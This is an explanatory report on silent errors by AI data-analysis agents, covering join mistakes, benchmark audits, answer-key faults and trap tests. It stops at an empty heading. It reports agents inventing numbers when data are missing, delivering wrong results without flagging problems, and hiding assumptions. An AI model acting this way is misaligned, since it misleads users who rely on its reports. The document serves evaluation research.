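# Silent errors in data analysis by AI agents and whether reviewers catch them

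## What a silent error is and how its detection is measured

Data analysis turns stored records into an answer to a question, such as what a shop's orders were worth last quarter or whether a drug lowers blood pressure. AI agents now do part of this work. An agent is a language model that plans an analysis, writes and runs the code, reads the output and continues until it delivers an answer. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reports that Claude handles 95% of the company's internal business analytics queries, with an accuracy of about 95%.

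A silent error is a plausible but wrong result that arrives without a crash, a warning or an admission of failure. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition and explains that such errors matter in a long analysis because every later step can build on the wrong number, whereas a missing file would stop the run. Anthropic describes several safeguards against wrong answers and acknowledges that none of them fully catches silent errors.

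### From the question to the report

Suppose a manager asks what last quarter's orders were worth. The agent first has to find the right data, which can be hard. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a company with 70,000 datasets, many of them near-duplicates. Some tables include logged-out users and others don't, and employees lose time working out which ones do. After choosing its files, the agent looks at their columns and cleans the data by removing repeated records, dealing with blanks and putting dates into one format. It then joins tables, combining them by matching rows on a shared column called the key. Finally, it computes the total and writes the report.

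The OpenAI agent can return to earlier steps at any point. If a join or filter returns no rows, for example, it investigates, changes its approach and tries again. This loop repairs faults that have a visible symptom, but a join that returns slightly too many rows has none unless someone counts them.

Running the code is a weak test because the software checks only whether each operation is possible, for example whether the column exists, the values are numbers and the brackets match. It has no access to the manager's question. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) tests agents on data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. It counts an answer as correct only if the program runs and produces valid output, and the dataset, filters, shape of the result, values and unit are all right. A silent error is an output that passes the first of these six checks and fails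 at least one of the others. Programmers can write tests that software must pass, but Anthropic points out that in business analytics there is often a single correct answer from a single correct source, and no deterministic way to prove that the agent has found it.

### Three orders and four payments

A small example shows how this happens. A shop has three orders, worth 100, 200 and 300. The customers paid for the first two in one go and for the third in two instalments, so the payments table has four rows. To report orders and payments together, an agent joins the two tables on the order number:

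| Order number | Order value | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 300 | 150 |
| 3 | 300 | 150 |

Every row is true, but order 3 matches two payments, so the order and its value appear twice. If the agent sums the order value column, it gets 900, although the orders were worth 600. Google Cloud's *Understanding symmetric aggregates* shows the same fault with orders and the items in them, where a total of 124.84 comes out as 223.44.

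No warning appears, partly by design. In pandas, a widely used Python library for tables, the join function checks the keys only if the programmer sets an option called "validate". Even that may not help, because the setting "one to many" only makes the library confirm that no order number occurs twice in the orders table. None does, so the join goes through. A comparable library for R, dplyr, once did warn about this case. *dplyr 1.1.1* (Vaughan, 2023) explains that the developers withdrew the warning because it fired too often, since joins in which one row matches several are common and usually intended. The library now warns by default only when rows on both sides have several matches. The join of orders to payments is legitimate, and the mistake is in what the agent sums afterwards.

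A row count would have revealed the error, because there were three orders before the join and four rows after it. Comparing the total before and after the join, 600 against 900, would have been a more direct check.

A join can also cause the opposite error, a missing row. Suppose the customer has not yet paid for order 2 and has paid for order 3 in a single payment. An inner join, the default in pandas, keeps only rows with a match in both tables. Order 2 drops out, so the row count falls from three to two and the total is 400. PostgreSQL's *Joins Between Tables* shows the same error with weather records. Hayward has no entry in the table of cities, so its weather is missing from the result. A left outer join would keep Hayward and leave the city's details blank.

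Row counts can miss errors, though. If order 2 is unpaid and order 3 is again paid in two instalments, order 2's row disappears and order 3's appears twice. There are still three rows, with a total of 700. Counting distinct order numbers would catch the error, because only two are left.

If orders 1 and 2 are both unpaid, the join returns order 3 twice and the total is 600, which is right by accident. A comparison of final answers would mark this as correct, but Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, count such cases as failures because the same code will give a wrong answer as soon as the data change.

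Real agents make both kinds of join error. Yan and colleagues describe an agent that had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It merged them without specifying which rows matched, so every row in one ranking was paired with every row in the other, which produced a tidy table of 25 rows. In another run, an inner join dropped a whole year from the data.

### Errors outside the join

Data cleaning can also introduce silent errors. If three people report incomes of 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 and a fourth leaves the box empty, an agent that fills the blank with a zero to complete the column lowers the average from 30,000 to 22,500. Leaving blanks alone can cause errors too. When joining tables, pandas matches empty keys with each other, so a payment without an order number can be matched to an unrelated order that also lacks one.

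A scope error is using the wrong rows or the wrong period in a calculation. One of Necula's examples is using the total population when the question calls for the labour force. If a town has 100 people, 50 of them in the labour force and 5 of those without a job, the unemployment rate is 10%. Dividing by the total population instead gives 5%, which is wrong but believable.

A statistical error can occur even when every row of data is correct. For example, if a drug trial measures the blood pressure of ten patients twenty times each, an agent that treats the 200 readings as independent observations is using the wrong unit of analysis. If each patient's readings are nearly identical, all 200 provide little more information than ten would, and the agent understates the standard error (the usual measure of uncertainty) by a factor of about 4.5, the square root of twenty. A difference that could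 easily be due to chance then looks firmly established.

A single ordinary question can lead to most of these mistakes. Dutta and Moharir imagine an analyst who asks in which region the average active customer brought in the most revenue last quarter, not counting trial accounts. The agent might total the revenue instead of averaging it, include the trial accounts, group by sales office instead of region, use the calendar quarter when the company means its fiscal one, or join customers to revenue by name when names are not unique. The agent would still answer with the name of a region in each case, so the analyst couldn't tell from the answer which mistake, if any, it had made.

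Yan and colleagues assign each silent error one of five primary categories: the agent selects the wrong data, transforms them wrongly, miscalculates, delivers the wrong output, or relies on data that it made up or cannot support. The categories overlap, so any breakdown by category is approximate. For example, the 900 above could go under transformation, because of the join, or under calculation, because of the sum.

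### Neighbouring failures

A non-delivery is a run that ends without a usable answer. It wastes time, but the user knows that something failed. The silent error rate depends on whether non-deliveries are counted in the total. If an agent attempts ten tasks, gets four right and three wrong, and crashes on the other three, silent errors make up 30% of its runs and 43% of its answers. Necula divides by the number of answers. A system that crashes less often may therefore deliver more silent errors even as its rate per answer falls.

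A harder case arises when an agent cannot read a file, invents numbers and carries on. The person who receives the report gets no more warning of this than of a bad join. Yan and colleagues count it as a silent error, so the totals from their audit include invented data as well as errors like bad joins. The two have different causes and remedies. Checking row counts won't reveal an invented figure, so a reviewer has to trace it back to its source.

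Competent analysts also differ on some choices. Anthropic gives the example of "active users", which requires deciding which actions make a user active, whether fraudulent accounts count, and how many days to cover. When a request is unclear, OpenAI's agent asks for clarification and, if nobody replies, uses a default such as the last seven or 30 days. It also lists its assumptions next to the answer, so the reader can object to them. An unstated default is more dangerous because a reader who had a different period in mind will misinterpret the number.

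In the shop example, one analyst might report 600, the value of the orders, while another might report 450, the money received with the last instalment still outstanding. Both figures are defensible if the report says what they measure, but 900 is an error because no reading of the question gives it. Many real cases are less clear, and Dutta and Moharir note that an answer may differ from a benchmark's reference simply because it rests on another defensible interpretation.

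### Detection rate and precision

The detection rate, or recall, of a human or automated reviewer is the share of the errors in a finished analysis that the reviewer finds. Precision is the share of the reviewer's reported errors that are real.

- Detection rate = real errors found ÷ real errors present
- Precision = real errors found ÷ all errors reported

Suppose an analysis contains ten errors. One reviewer reports twelve problems, six of them real, for a detection rate of 60% and a precision of 50%. A more cautious reviewer reports three problems, all real, for a detection rate of 30% and a precision of 100%. Neither measure means much alone. A reviewer who objects to every line will catch every error, but the review will be useless because its precision is so low, and precision falls further when real errors are rare.

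Detection rate and precision are hard to measure for different reasons. Measuring the detection rate requires a complete list of the errors, including those that everybody missed, and no such list exists for ordinary work. Measuring precision requires somebody to check each reported problem. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) inserted 100 known errors into ten psychology papers, so it could measure how many of those errors the AI reviewers detected. But the reviewers returned between 125 and 704 comments each, and nobody established how many were correct. A comment that matched no inserted error could still be correct, since the original papers had flaws of their own.

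### Four study designs

A figure of 70% may mean that an agent answered 70% of its questions correctly, or that a reviewer found 70% of the planted errors. Such figures come from four kinds of study.

Scored benchmarks give an agent fixed questions and compare its answers with an answer key. They measure how often the final answer departs from the key, but not whether a reviewer would have noticed, and the scores are fair only if the key and its rules are. Necula's first instructions for her own benchmark did not tell the agent how to label the entries in a ranking or how to write the unit, and the scoring program rejected answers whose figures were exactly right. This lowered the measured share of correct answers by 23.4 percentage points in the condition where the agent received background on the dataset and could repair failed programs. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at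 "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) examines 930 database queries that a benchmark had scored as incorrect and reports that 627 of them returned the expected data plus unnecessary columns, which most people would ignore.

In a trap test, researchers alter the data or the question so that the right response is to stop or ask. *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, deletes a column that the answer depends on or inserts two conflicting values for the same fact. An agent earns full credit if it declines for the right reason and half credit if it mentions the problem but answers anyway. Such tests measure whether an agent notices that the data don't support an answer, but not how often real data have these problems.

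In an expert audit, specialists read complete analyses and list the errors they find. They can find errors that no answer key anticipated, but they cannot count the ones they overlook. Studies of incidents in working systems share this weakness. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), which covers eight weeks of one such system, acknowledges that its collection includes only failures that were eventually detected. The system's two operators, one human and one AI, classified the failures without an independent annotator.

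Planted-error experiments insert known errors and count how many a reviewer finds. They are the most direct way to measure a detection rate, but they cannot show whether the reviewer would do as well on the errors that people and agents actually make. The measured rate also depends on which errors are planted. Litvak's first set was so basic that AI models found nearly everything, and he had to make the errors subtler, partly by deleting information that a careful reader would notice was missing. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), average detection is higher for blatant errors than for subtle ones for almost every system, so a different mix would have produced a different overall rate. Planted-error experiments can measure false alarms only if they also include sound work. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of agents that extract values from technical datasheets, includes such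 work by having the detector judge 207 results from ordinary runs as well as the runs with planted failures.

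## Benchmarks with answer keys and the wrong results they expose

Yan and colleagues used three scored benchmarks, DABStep, KramaBench and DA-Code, to count how often a failed run ends in a normal-looking wrong result.

### The three benchmarks

The questions in DABStep come from the internal queries of Adyen, a company that processes card payments for merchants (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, *DABstep*, 2025). The files include 138,000 anonymised payments, 1,000 fee rules and a business manual, according to *Do LLMs Dream of Discrete Algorithms?* (2025). An easy question is which card scheme had the highest average fraud rate in 2023. A hard one is how a merchant's fees would change if the merchant moved to another business category. The agent has to learn from the manual how fees work, find the merchant's payments, decide which of the 1,000 rules apply under the old and new categories,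 and add up the difference. If it overlooks a condition in one rule, the result still looks like a reasonable amount.

Each DABStep question has one correct answer, either a word, a number or a short list. The question includes formatting instructions, such as rounding to two decimals. The scoring program accepts equivalent forms such as 42 and 42.00 but gives no partial credit.

Egg and colleagues created the 450 tasks from 95 core questions by changing the month, the merchant or a threshold. The 378 hard tasks come from only 23 core questions, so an agent that misreads one fee rule can fail about 16 tasks for the same reason.

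*KramaBench* (Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on finding the data. Its 104 tasks draw on 1,700 files from six fields: archaeology, astronomy, biomedicine, environmental science, law and wildfires. In the full version, the agent receives a question and a whole collection of mixed files, many of them irrelevant, while an easier version provides only the files it needs. Scores can be fractional. According to a comparison of benchmarks in *DataSpace* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the scoring relies partly on language models as judges.

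DA-Code (Huang et al., 2024) covers a broader range of work. Of its 500 tasks, 300 are exploratory analysis, divided fairly evenly between finding insights, manipulating data, running statistical analyses and drawing charts. The rest are data wrangling (getting raw files into usable shape) and machine learning. The agent often has to produce a table, a chart or a set of predictions instead of a single number, and results can earn partial credit.

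Published scores on these benchmarks go out of date quickly. In early 2025, the best model that Egg and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered 14.55% of the hard DABStep questions correctly. By September 2026, the best system that Yan and colleagues compared got 47.1%. On the easy questions, where scores were already high, the best score rose only from 81% to 86%.

| Benchmark | Tasks | DS-STAR | Best of seven systems |
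|---|---|---|---|
| KramaBench, all files | 104 | 48.4% | 72.3% |
| DA-Code | 500 | 46.4% | 52.9% |
| DABStep | 450 | 32.9% | 52.4% |

All the scores in the table come from agents running on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Yan and colleagues' own system, RADAR, scores highest each time. It checks single operations while the analysis runs. On KramaBench they also tried OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with which RADAR reached 73.8% and the best of the other agents reached 61.0%. Human experts scored 76.8% in KramaBench's own study, about three tasks more than RADAR.

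DS-STAR, the strongest of the older agents on DA-Code and DABStep, scores 48.4% on KramaBench when it has to find the right files itself and 58.0% when it is given them. Most of its lost marks therefore come from something other than failing to find the files.

### The failed runs of DS-STAR

DS-STAR is a fair agent to examine because it already checks its own work. It first analyses the files, then repeatedly tests its plan against its code and the results. Yan and colleagues ran it on all 1,054 tasks and examined the 580 runs that scored zero. In 405 of these, the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting a problem. In 84 it delivered nothing usable, and the remaining 91 failed in other ways.

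These 405 errors make up 69.8% of the zero-scored runs, 38.4% of all runs, and 41.8% of the 970 runs that delivered something. The last rate applies to someone who has a finished answer from the agent.

The five categories of silent error were not equally common:

- Wrong scope or selection is the most frequent, at 17.6% of delivered answers.
- Wrong transformation follows at 12.4%.
- Wrong calculation, wrong output, and fabricated or unsupported data make up the remaining 11.8% between them.

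That is about 171, 120 and 114 errors. Wrong output is the category most open to doubt, because an answer in the wrong form can score zero even when its figures are right.

The 25-row table made from two top-five rankings and the year lost in an inner join both come from this audit. A reader who knew the task would probably notice 25 rows instead of five, but a year missing from a long series, or from its average, is much harder to see.

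The audit's weak point is its labelling. Yan and colleagues don't report who assigned the categories, whether a person or a language model did it, or how often two labellers agreed. This affects the breakdown more than the total of 405, because the zero scores come from the benchmarks. But the total still depends on a judgement about which zero-scored runs looked normal, and so counted as silent errors rather than other failures, and they report no second opinion on it.

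The breakdown also depends heavily on a few questions. DS-STAR's scores imply that about 302 of the 580 zero-scored runs came from DABStep, and about 292 of those were hard tasks. About half of the audited failures therefore trace back to 23 core questions about card payments. If the agent tends to select the wrong fee rules, that one habit will be counted many times, and wrong selection will look like the typical mistake of data agents in general.

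The audit did not cover runs that earned partial credit. DABStep gives no partial credit, but KramaBench and DA-Code do, and a busy reader is likely to accept a table with nine correct columns and one wrong one. By a rough estimate from the published averages, about 326 runs on these two benchmarks scored above zero, and together they earned about 282 of a possible 326 points. Each run lost less than one point, so at least 40 or so must have fallen short of full marks. Some of these may be machine learning tasks where the agent's predictions were merely less accurate than the reference, but others are presumably silent errors that the 41.8% leaves out.

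The audited runs used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Yan and colleagues also give scores for GPT-5.6 Luna but no count of its silent errors, and the scores aren't enough to infer one. Switching from DeepSeek to Luna raised DS-STAR's score on KramaBench from 48.4% to 53.0% but lowered the score of another agent, smolagents Deep Research, from 53.2% to 50.4%.

### Whether stronger models make fewer silent errors

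With a better model, an agent could score higher because it crashes less often or because the answers it delivers are wrong less often. Only the second improvement makes a delivered answer more trustworthy.

ELT-Bench tests whether agents can build data pipelines. An agent must first copy data from databases, web services and files into a warehouse, then transform it into the tables that the task specifies. In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) kept the agent software fixed and replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The number of tasks with all data loaded rose from 37 to 96 out of 100, and the number of correct output tables rose from 2 to 46 out of 203.

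The newer model did better at both stages. It completed loading in nearly every task, but most of its finished tables were still wrong. At most 37 of the older model's tasks got past loading, so no more than 37 could end in complete but incorrect tables, compared with 81 for the newer model. Some of those 81 were unfairly marked wrong, as the next part explains, but 69 contained at least one genuine mistake by the agent. The newer model produced many more correct tables, but it also made silent errors in more tasks because it rarely failed at loading and so reached the stage where they could occur more often.

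More recent models show a similar pattern. *AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve agents, each combining one of three models with one of four harnesses (the software around a model that runs its code and manages its memory). Of the benchmark's 344 tasks, 102 come from the business of Ant Group, a Chinese financial company. The reference solutions average 114 lines of code. Eleven of the twelve agents finished at least 94% of their runs, and seven finished more than 99%, but the best score was 48.8%, from the Kimi-K2.5 model in OpenAI's Codex harness.

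Several of the scoring methods give partial credit, so a score of 48.8% doesn't mean that 51.2% of the answers were wrong. Still, neither crashes nor a lack of time can explain the shortfall. Nearly all runs (99.7%) finished, and fewer than 0.6% of tasks exceeded the overall limits. When Sun and colleagues reran such tasks with more generous limits, the scores did not improve significantly.

Crashes in the middle of a run seem to matter even less. The best agent in the comparison had the lowest step success rate, at 59.5%. It tried things quickly, read the error messages and tried again.

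Sun and colleagues sorted failures into ten categories. Three are technical: exceeding the overall limits, exceeding the time limit for one step, and failing to repair an error. The other seven correspond to stages of the work, from reading files to drawing charts, and the largest share falls under data analysis, which includes validation, summaries and statistical calculations. Among finer-grained skills, aligning and merging data is one of the three lowest-scoring. Language models scored these skills by comparing each solution with the reference, so the ranking is only suggestive.

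Li and colleagues tested stronger models and examined the failures more closely, using DataSpace, a benchmark of 410 tasks on funds, shares, the economy and health records. A typical task comes with 20 files, including databases, long PDFs and sometimes a video. In one example, the agent has to list the funds that beat their category's benchmark and triggered an alert. The alert rule is in a video, the benchmarks are in a PDF and the daily prices are in a database. The answer must be a table, and one missing row or extra column makes it wrong.

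Grok 4.5, from xAI, got 66.3% of the tasks right, GPT-5.6 Sol got 64.6%, and MiniMax M3, the weakest of the six models, got 28.5%. Li and colleagues then traced 136 of Grok's 138 failures step by step. In 123 of them, about 90%, the agent submitted a table that did not match the answer key. The other 13 ended without an answer.

However, many of these tables would not have misled anyone. In 60 cases the agent had the result it needed but added or left out columns when it wrote the file. A reader can ignore an extra column and will usually notice a missing one. Without these cases, 63 wrong tables remain, about 16% of the 395 that Grok delivered with a known verdict. This is the lowest such rate in these studies, though the tasks and definitions differ too much for a direct comparison with DS-STAR's 41.8%.

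The causes of failure also differ. Wrong scope or selection was the most common cause for DS-STAR, but only three of Grok's 136 failures came from choosing the wrong source. Another 31 came from misunderstanding the question, and 21 from errors in extracting values from a file or matching them to the right entity. Part of the difference is in how the two schemes classify errors. For example, reading "last quarter" as the calendar quarter would be classified as selecting the wrong rows under one scheme and as misunderstanding the question under the other.

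All six models in the comparison were less accurate on tasks that require a join than on tasks that don't, by 9.7 to 19.8 percentage points. Tasks with joins may also be harder in other ways, so the join may not be the only cause.

Stronger models probably make fewer silent errors on the same tasks, as well as crashing less. MiniMax M3 failed 293 DataSpace tasks. For it to have submitted no more wrong tables than Grok, at least 170 of those failures would have to be runs without an answer, which is possible but would be a great many. Li and colleagues traced only Grok's failures, so the number of wrong tables MiniMax M3 submitted is unknown. The studies do establish that as agents get better at finishing tasks, a larger share of their remaining failures looks like success. The newest models in these comparisons date from about July 2026, and later ones may well do better.

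Accuracy also depends on the harness. The model MiMo-V2.5 ranged from 31.0% to 46.3% accuracy on DataSpace across five harnesses. An error rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model and harness, and a buyer can't look it up from the model's name alone.

### Faults in the answer keys

All these rates depend on the answer key being correct. Zanoli and colleagues doubted that ELT-Bench's key was correct, because a transformation score of 22.66% seemed low for a model that did well on similar work elsewhere. They took the 81 tasks where the agent's output was complete but failed, with 660 mismatched columns in total, and had another agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, find out why each column differed from the key and write a query that reproduced the key exactly. It succeeded for 630 columns. A data engineer then reviewed every report and decided whether the original agent or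 the benchmark was at fault.

The benchmark was at fault for 218 of the 660 columns, or 33.0%:

| Cause of the mismatch | Columns |
|---|---|
| Agent: faulty query logic | 221 |
| Agent: wrong type of join | 157 |
| Agent: other mistakes | 64 |
| Benchmark: scoring program rejected an equivalent answer | 156 |
| Benchmark: ambiguous description | 32 |
| Benchmark: wrong value in the key | 30 |

One column had the description "The GNP growth rate of the country". The agent gave the rates as fractions and the key had percentages (0.0441 and 4.41 for Aruba), so the scoring program rejected all 178 values. Another column was supposed to flag posts by "the most influential user". The key's values made sense only if this meant a user with a reputation score of exactly 995, which ranked 306th, and not users with scores above 87,000.

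Wrong joins account for 157 of the agent's own 442 mistakes, more than a third. Usually an inner join dropped valid rows or a full outer join added spurious ones, the same two errors as in the shop example.

Zanoli and colleagues relaxed the scoring program where it had been too rigid and removed the 30 columns with wrong values. They kept the ambiguous descriptions because they thought an agent should be able to handle them. The same agent's score rose from 22.66% to 32.51%.

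Excluding mismatches that were the benchmark's fault lowers the silent error rate more when errors are counted by column than by task. A third of the mismatched columns were the benchmark's fault, but most tasks with such a column also had a mismatch that was the agent's fault. Only 12 of the 81 failed tasks (15%) contained no mistake by the agent.

This audit is better documented than the one of DS-STAR. Three annotators independently sorted a sample of 50 columns and agreed on the exact category 79.3% of the time. Its method is still biased, because a query that reproduces the key shows what the benchmark's creators computed, which may not be what the question called for. Where the agent's reading of the question was also defensible, the reviewer had to choose between the two readings. Human engineers checked a sample of 15 columns that still failed under the relaxed program and judged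 seven to be equivalent to the key, so even the corrected score may be too low.

Repairing an answer key can also be hard. Three data engineers each wrote their own queries for the 30 columns with wrong values, using the description and the source data. Pairs of engineers agreed on an average of only 57.8% of the columns, and all three got different results for six columns.

Benchmarks for scientific data analysis have comparable faults. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchGuard, a tool that has a language model look for contradictions between a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring program and software environment. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 tasks that nine subject experts had helped to validate, BenchGuard found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators later confirmed. One task named a file of heart recordings sampled at 1,000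 hertz, but its reference solution read a different file sampled at 100 hertz. Another required chemical formulas in SMILES notation, but its scoring program looked for drug names.

When experts re-reviewed 50 of the biology tasks in BIXBench, they revised 17. Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 issues, 21 of which were instructions that left out something essential, such as which genes to include. BenchGuard also flagged a task that the experts had not revised. The task's reference program drops two samples that the instructions never mention, so an agent that follows the instructions and keeps every sample gets a different answer from the key. Dropping the samples may have been sound biology, but an auditor could reasonably have called it a silent error if an agent had done it without saying so.

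Faults like these distort error counts more than their overall frequency suggests, because they are concentrated among the failures. In ELT-Bench, 218 of the 2,494 columns (9%) have a benchmark fault, but they make up 33% of the mismatches. This share grows as agents improve, since an agent that made no mistakes would fail only where the benchmark was wrong.

The faults described so far make agents look worse than they are. A key or scoring program can also accept wrong work, which hides silent errors. Tu and colleagues report that after the ScienceAgentBench team repaired its benchmark, four results for small Qwen3 models rose by 0.3 to 2.0 percentage points and one fell from 43.1% to 41.2%. The fall is weak evidence that the original benchmark accepted wrong work, because it was on a different metric from the four rises.

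Stronger evidence comes from SWE-bench, a software engineering benchmark in which agents repair faults in real programs. According to *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and found that 61.1% had tests that could reject valid solutions. The benchmark's maintainers then drew a cleaner set of 500 from the tasks that passed. A year later, 26 of those 500 turned out to have tests that accepted wrong repairs.

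Zhang and colleagues therefore test the official scoring programs before relying on them. They give each program work of known quality, such as the reference solution, an empty submission, and the reference solution with one line missing or one output file corrupted. A sound program accepts the first and rejects the rest. They also repeat the scoring to check that the verdict stays the same, and a person decides any case where the program's verdict differs from the intended one. After these checks they kept 138 tasks from the cleaner SWE-bench set and 39 from TB-Science, a benchmark of scientific computing tasks. Tasks were also dropped when the reference solution failed to run in the test environment, so these numbers can't be read as defect rates. The procedure would suit data analysis well, where a damaged submission could be a table with one year removed.

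A faulty analysis is more likely to be accepted when the answer is short. There are only a few card schemes, so an agent that computes the fraud rate incorrectly may still name the right one. Egg and colleagues vary the months and merchants partly to make lucky guesses less likely. An answer key also can't reveal an unsuitable statistical method that happens to give the expected figure. DataSpace has the most thorough safeguards of the benchmarks here. Two experts solved each task without seeing the reference answer, and a task entered the benchmark only once both agreed on the result and the scoring rules. Its answers are also complete tables, which are hard to get right by luck.

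Yan and colleagues report no check of the answer keys behind their 405 silent errors. Among failed ELT-Bench tasks, 15% were the benchmark's fault. If the same share applied to the 405 errors, about 60 would be correct answers, and the silent error rate would fall from 41.8% of delivered answers to about 36%. This is only an illustration, because the three benchmarks have different keys and scoring programs. A similar adjustment for wrong answers that were marked correct isn't possible even as an illustration, because the audit covered only runs that scored zero and left out the 474 that scored higher.

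## Tests that hide a trap in the data or the question

Benchmarks such as DABStep only ask questions that the files can answer, a guarantee that real requests lack. Trap tests drop this guarantee.

### Missing and contradictory data

For TrustDABench, Shi and colleagues took questions about spreadsheets and CSV files from two existing benchmarks and made them unanswerable in seven ways. Five remove something the answer depends on, such as a column, some values or a whole file. The other two create a contradiction by giving two values for one fact or putting the same header on two different columns. Language models made and checked the edits. Ten experts then voted on whether the items were valid, and the team kept only those with at least 90% of votes in favor.

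One test question is how many range hoods a company launched, according to its ledger. The ledger gives 43 units for one model, and the researchers added a second record with the same model and barcodes but 25 units. The total is 1,151 if the first record is right and 1,133 if the second is. Claude Sonnet 5 counted both records and reported 1,176, which is wrong in either case.

GPT-5.5 did best of the eight models, with 24.2% of the available credit. Qwen3.7-Max got 14.9%, Claude Sonnet 5 got 13.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 7.0%. Across all models, the average was 16.5% when something was missing but only 0.5% when the data conflicted. One likely reason is that a missing column often makes the code fail, which forces the agent to react, while a contradictory record causes no error.

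Agents that react to missing data may still fill the gap with a guess. One question required agents to count the people who appear in both of two lists, but the researchers had removed one list. Qwen3.6-27B noticed that the file was missing and still answered zero, although the original answer was 30. In another item, the researchers had removed the column with employees' total scores. Gemini 3 Pro averaged four partial scores instead and reported that 16% of the staff were high performers. With the original column, the figure is at least 58%.

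The attempts that earned no credit include silent errors, runs without a usable answer, and refusals for the wrong reason. On the items from one of the two source benchmarks, 82% of attempts earned no credit, and about three quarters of these were silent errors, meaning unsupported answers with no sign of a problem. That is roughly 61% of all attempts on those items.

A few items are also open to dispute. One asks for averages over suppliers "with transaction data", and the researchers blanked the transaction amount for one of the 21 suppliers. Gemini 3 Pro averaged the other 20 amounts and got no credit. It should have mentioned the blank, but the question can be read as asking for that average.

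### The same information in a different layout

The other half of TrustDABench tests whether an agent still finds the correct answer after the table is edited in ways that leave that answer unchanged. The twelve kinds of edit include shuffling the rows, converting kilograms to grams and updating the label, splitting one table into several that share a key, and adding rows clearly marked as something other than real records. Shi and colleagues measure how often a model fails after an edit, counting only questions it answered correctly in their original form.

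Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest failure rate, 9.1%, while the small Qwen3-30B-A3B failed 37.0% of the time. GPT-5.5 was the best model at noticing unanswerable questions but had only the sixth-lowest failure rate, 13.2%, so a buyer can't infer one ability from the other.

The added rows worsened every model's results the most. In the shop example, an agent that sums the column without reading the labels could get 1,200 instead of 600 if a fourth row, labelled "Total", contained the value 600. Splitting or merging the sheets of a workbook had the second-largest effect on seven of the eight models, while shuffling rows or columns had little effect.

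Some of these failures are probably chance, because an agent may fail a question on a second attempt even if nothing has changed. But chance alone is unlikely to explain why the group of edits that includes the added rows caused failures 2.8 times as often as the mildest group.

### Requests with two readings

A request can be unclear even when the data are sound. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Martell and colleagues, 2026) takes 51 tasks in which an agent trains a model to predict one column of a table, and hides which column that is. One task is to forecast hourly bicycle rentals, which the original version lists in a column named "count". The altered version renames this column "val_1", adds an invented column "val_2" with the same distribution of values, and asks the agent to predict the "value". It also gives the other columns neutral names. The agent should ask which column the user means, or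 at least say that it had to choose.

Five models attempted each task in three versions: the original, an ambiguous one, and the ambiguous one with a chance to ask a single question, which another language model answered truthfully. When they couldn't ask about the ambiguous task, the models predicted the wrong column in 39% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 63% (GPT-5.4) of runs. Guessing between two equally plausible columns would give about 50%, so these rates are weak evidence of skill. Telling the user about the guess matters more, and no model presented its choice as an assumption the user could overrule in more than 4% of its final answers.

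Many of the agents had noticed the problem. Gemini 3 Flash mentioned the ambiguity in its reasoning or code in 64% of runs, but it never invited a correction in its final answers. It did state its choice in three quarters of those answers, which might alert a careful reader. On the bicycle task, the model recognized the disguised data and recalled that total rentals in the public dataset are the sum of casual and registered riders. It assumed "val_1" and "val_2" were those two columns and predicted their sum, which was the real total plus an invented number.

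Both models chose the intended column more often when they could ask questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 55% to 96% of runs, and GPT-5.4's rose from 27% to 71%. GPT-5.4's average score fell from 0.61 on the original tasks to 0.32 on the ambiguous ones, but rose to 0.52 when it could ask. The benefit could be smaller in an office, where a busy colleague may answer less promptly and less clearly than the language model that answered questions in the test.

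In another 61 tasks, Stoisser and colleagues hid how the predictions would be scored. One task is to detect cacti in aerial photographs. The original instructions explain that the score depends on how well the predicted probabilities separate photographs with a cactus from those without. The altered instructions mention only "a standard evaluation procedure", so an agent may submit a plain yes or no for each photograph and lose marks. Whichever model they used, agents acknowledged the missing scoring rule in their reasoning and code in fewer than 10% of runs.

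The reported rate of silent failure on these tasks, 16% to 62%, includes runs in which the agent made no real attempt and submitted, for example, the same value for every case. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, such runs made up 33% of the total whether or not it could ask for clarification, so the ambiguity probably didn't cause them. Runs that pursued a wrong objective are better evidence of the effect of ambiguity. They made up 5% to 18% of the total, depending on the model, when the agent couldn't ask, and at most 3% when it could.

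An agent that asks about everything would catch every ambiguity but annoy its users, so Stoisser and colleagues also counted the questions an agent asked on the original, clear tasks. They tried one instruction that allowed a question and a stricter one that discouraged unnecessary questions.

| Model | Hidden information | Question allowed: asked on ambiguous / clear tasks | Stricter instruction: asked on ambiguous / clear tasks |
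|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | column to predict | 98% / 51% | 94% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | scoring rule | 100% / 33% | 70% / 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | column to predict | 94% / 65% | 33% / 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | scoring rule | 100% / 87% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | column to predict | 100% / 100% | 67% / 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | scoring rule | 100% / 100% | 5% / 5% |

Under the stricter instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost perfect at spotting a hidden column, so current models can be capable of judging well when to ask. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the wording of the instruction mostly changed how often they asked overall. Many of the unnecessary questions were trivial. On the column tasks, 88% of those Claude Haiku 4.5 asked were about style.

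### Plots that contradict expectations

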